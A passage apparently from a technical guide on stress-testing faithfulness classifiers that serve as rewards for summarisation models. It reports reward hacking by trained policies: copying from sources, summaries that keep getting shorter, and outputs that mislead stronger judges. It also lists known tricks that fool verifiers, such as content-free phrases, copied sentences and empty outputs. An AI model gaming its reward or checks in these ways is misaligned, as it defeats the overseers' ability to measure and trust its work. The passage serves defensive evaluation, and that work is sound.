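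Another test moves the supporting passage to the beginning, middle and end of the document, then deletes it. The score should stay the same in all three positions and drop after the deletion. If it drops only when the passage is at the end of the document, truncation is the likely cause. If it stays high after the deletion, the classifier is relying on the claim's wording or on outside knowledge, or the document supports the claim elsewhere too. Mujahid and colleagues suggest moving evidence as a future test for long-document checkers. It works best for claims with a single source passage, since moving a sentence can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to or an exception from its rule.

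Testers can then swap names, numbers and roles in supported summaries, and paraphrase the same summaries for comparison. Scores should fall after the swaps and hold steady after the paraphrases. The known tricks are also worth trying: a content-free phrase, a few obvious facts, a true detail that the source doesn't mention, a sentence copied from the source and an empty output. A classifier that fails is unsafe as a reward. Passing doesn't prove that it is safe, because a policy tries many thousands of outputs and may find tricks the testers didn't think of.

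At every checkpoint, developers can track how long the outputs are, how much they copy, how many numbers they contain, and how often the model refuses, since these statistics take almost no compute. This would have exposed the copying policy of Pham and colleagues early, because its copied share nearly doubled within the first half of training. The statistics show that a policy has changed but not whether the change is bad. For example, the summaries of Roit and colleagues were shorter and also better. A measure of exact copying also misses near-copies with a few words changed.

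A second verifier helps catch the first one's mistakes if it is of a different kind. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five classifiers with the same design and training data, but their summaries still kept getting shorter. In their experiments with human preferences, an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models also missed some of the reward hacking that a separately trained, prompted language model detected. *PrefixNLI* (2025) sensibly uses both MiniCheck and GPT-4.1 to evaluate summaries.

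If the reward keeps rising while a second verifier's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first classifier. If both rise, the result is less clear, because the two models may share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose outputs misled a stronger judge as well as the one it trained against. A second verifier that measures only support also can't detect copying or empty answers, because those sentences are supported.

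Only human ratings measure the intended quality directly, and they need to be repeated throughout training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Raters should judge support and usefulness separately, without knowing which checkpoint wrote the text. They should rate a random sample of outputs, to estimate how common each fault is, as well as the outputs with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely to appear.

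A random sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 1% of them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to have a person rate one long answer, so rating the sample would cost $1,200 per checkpoint. The sample will often miss rarer faults, and raters may overlook errors in the outputs they check. Overlooked errors are a real risk with long documents, because a rater who skims the source may miss a correction late in the text that truncation also removed from the classifier's input.
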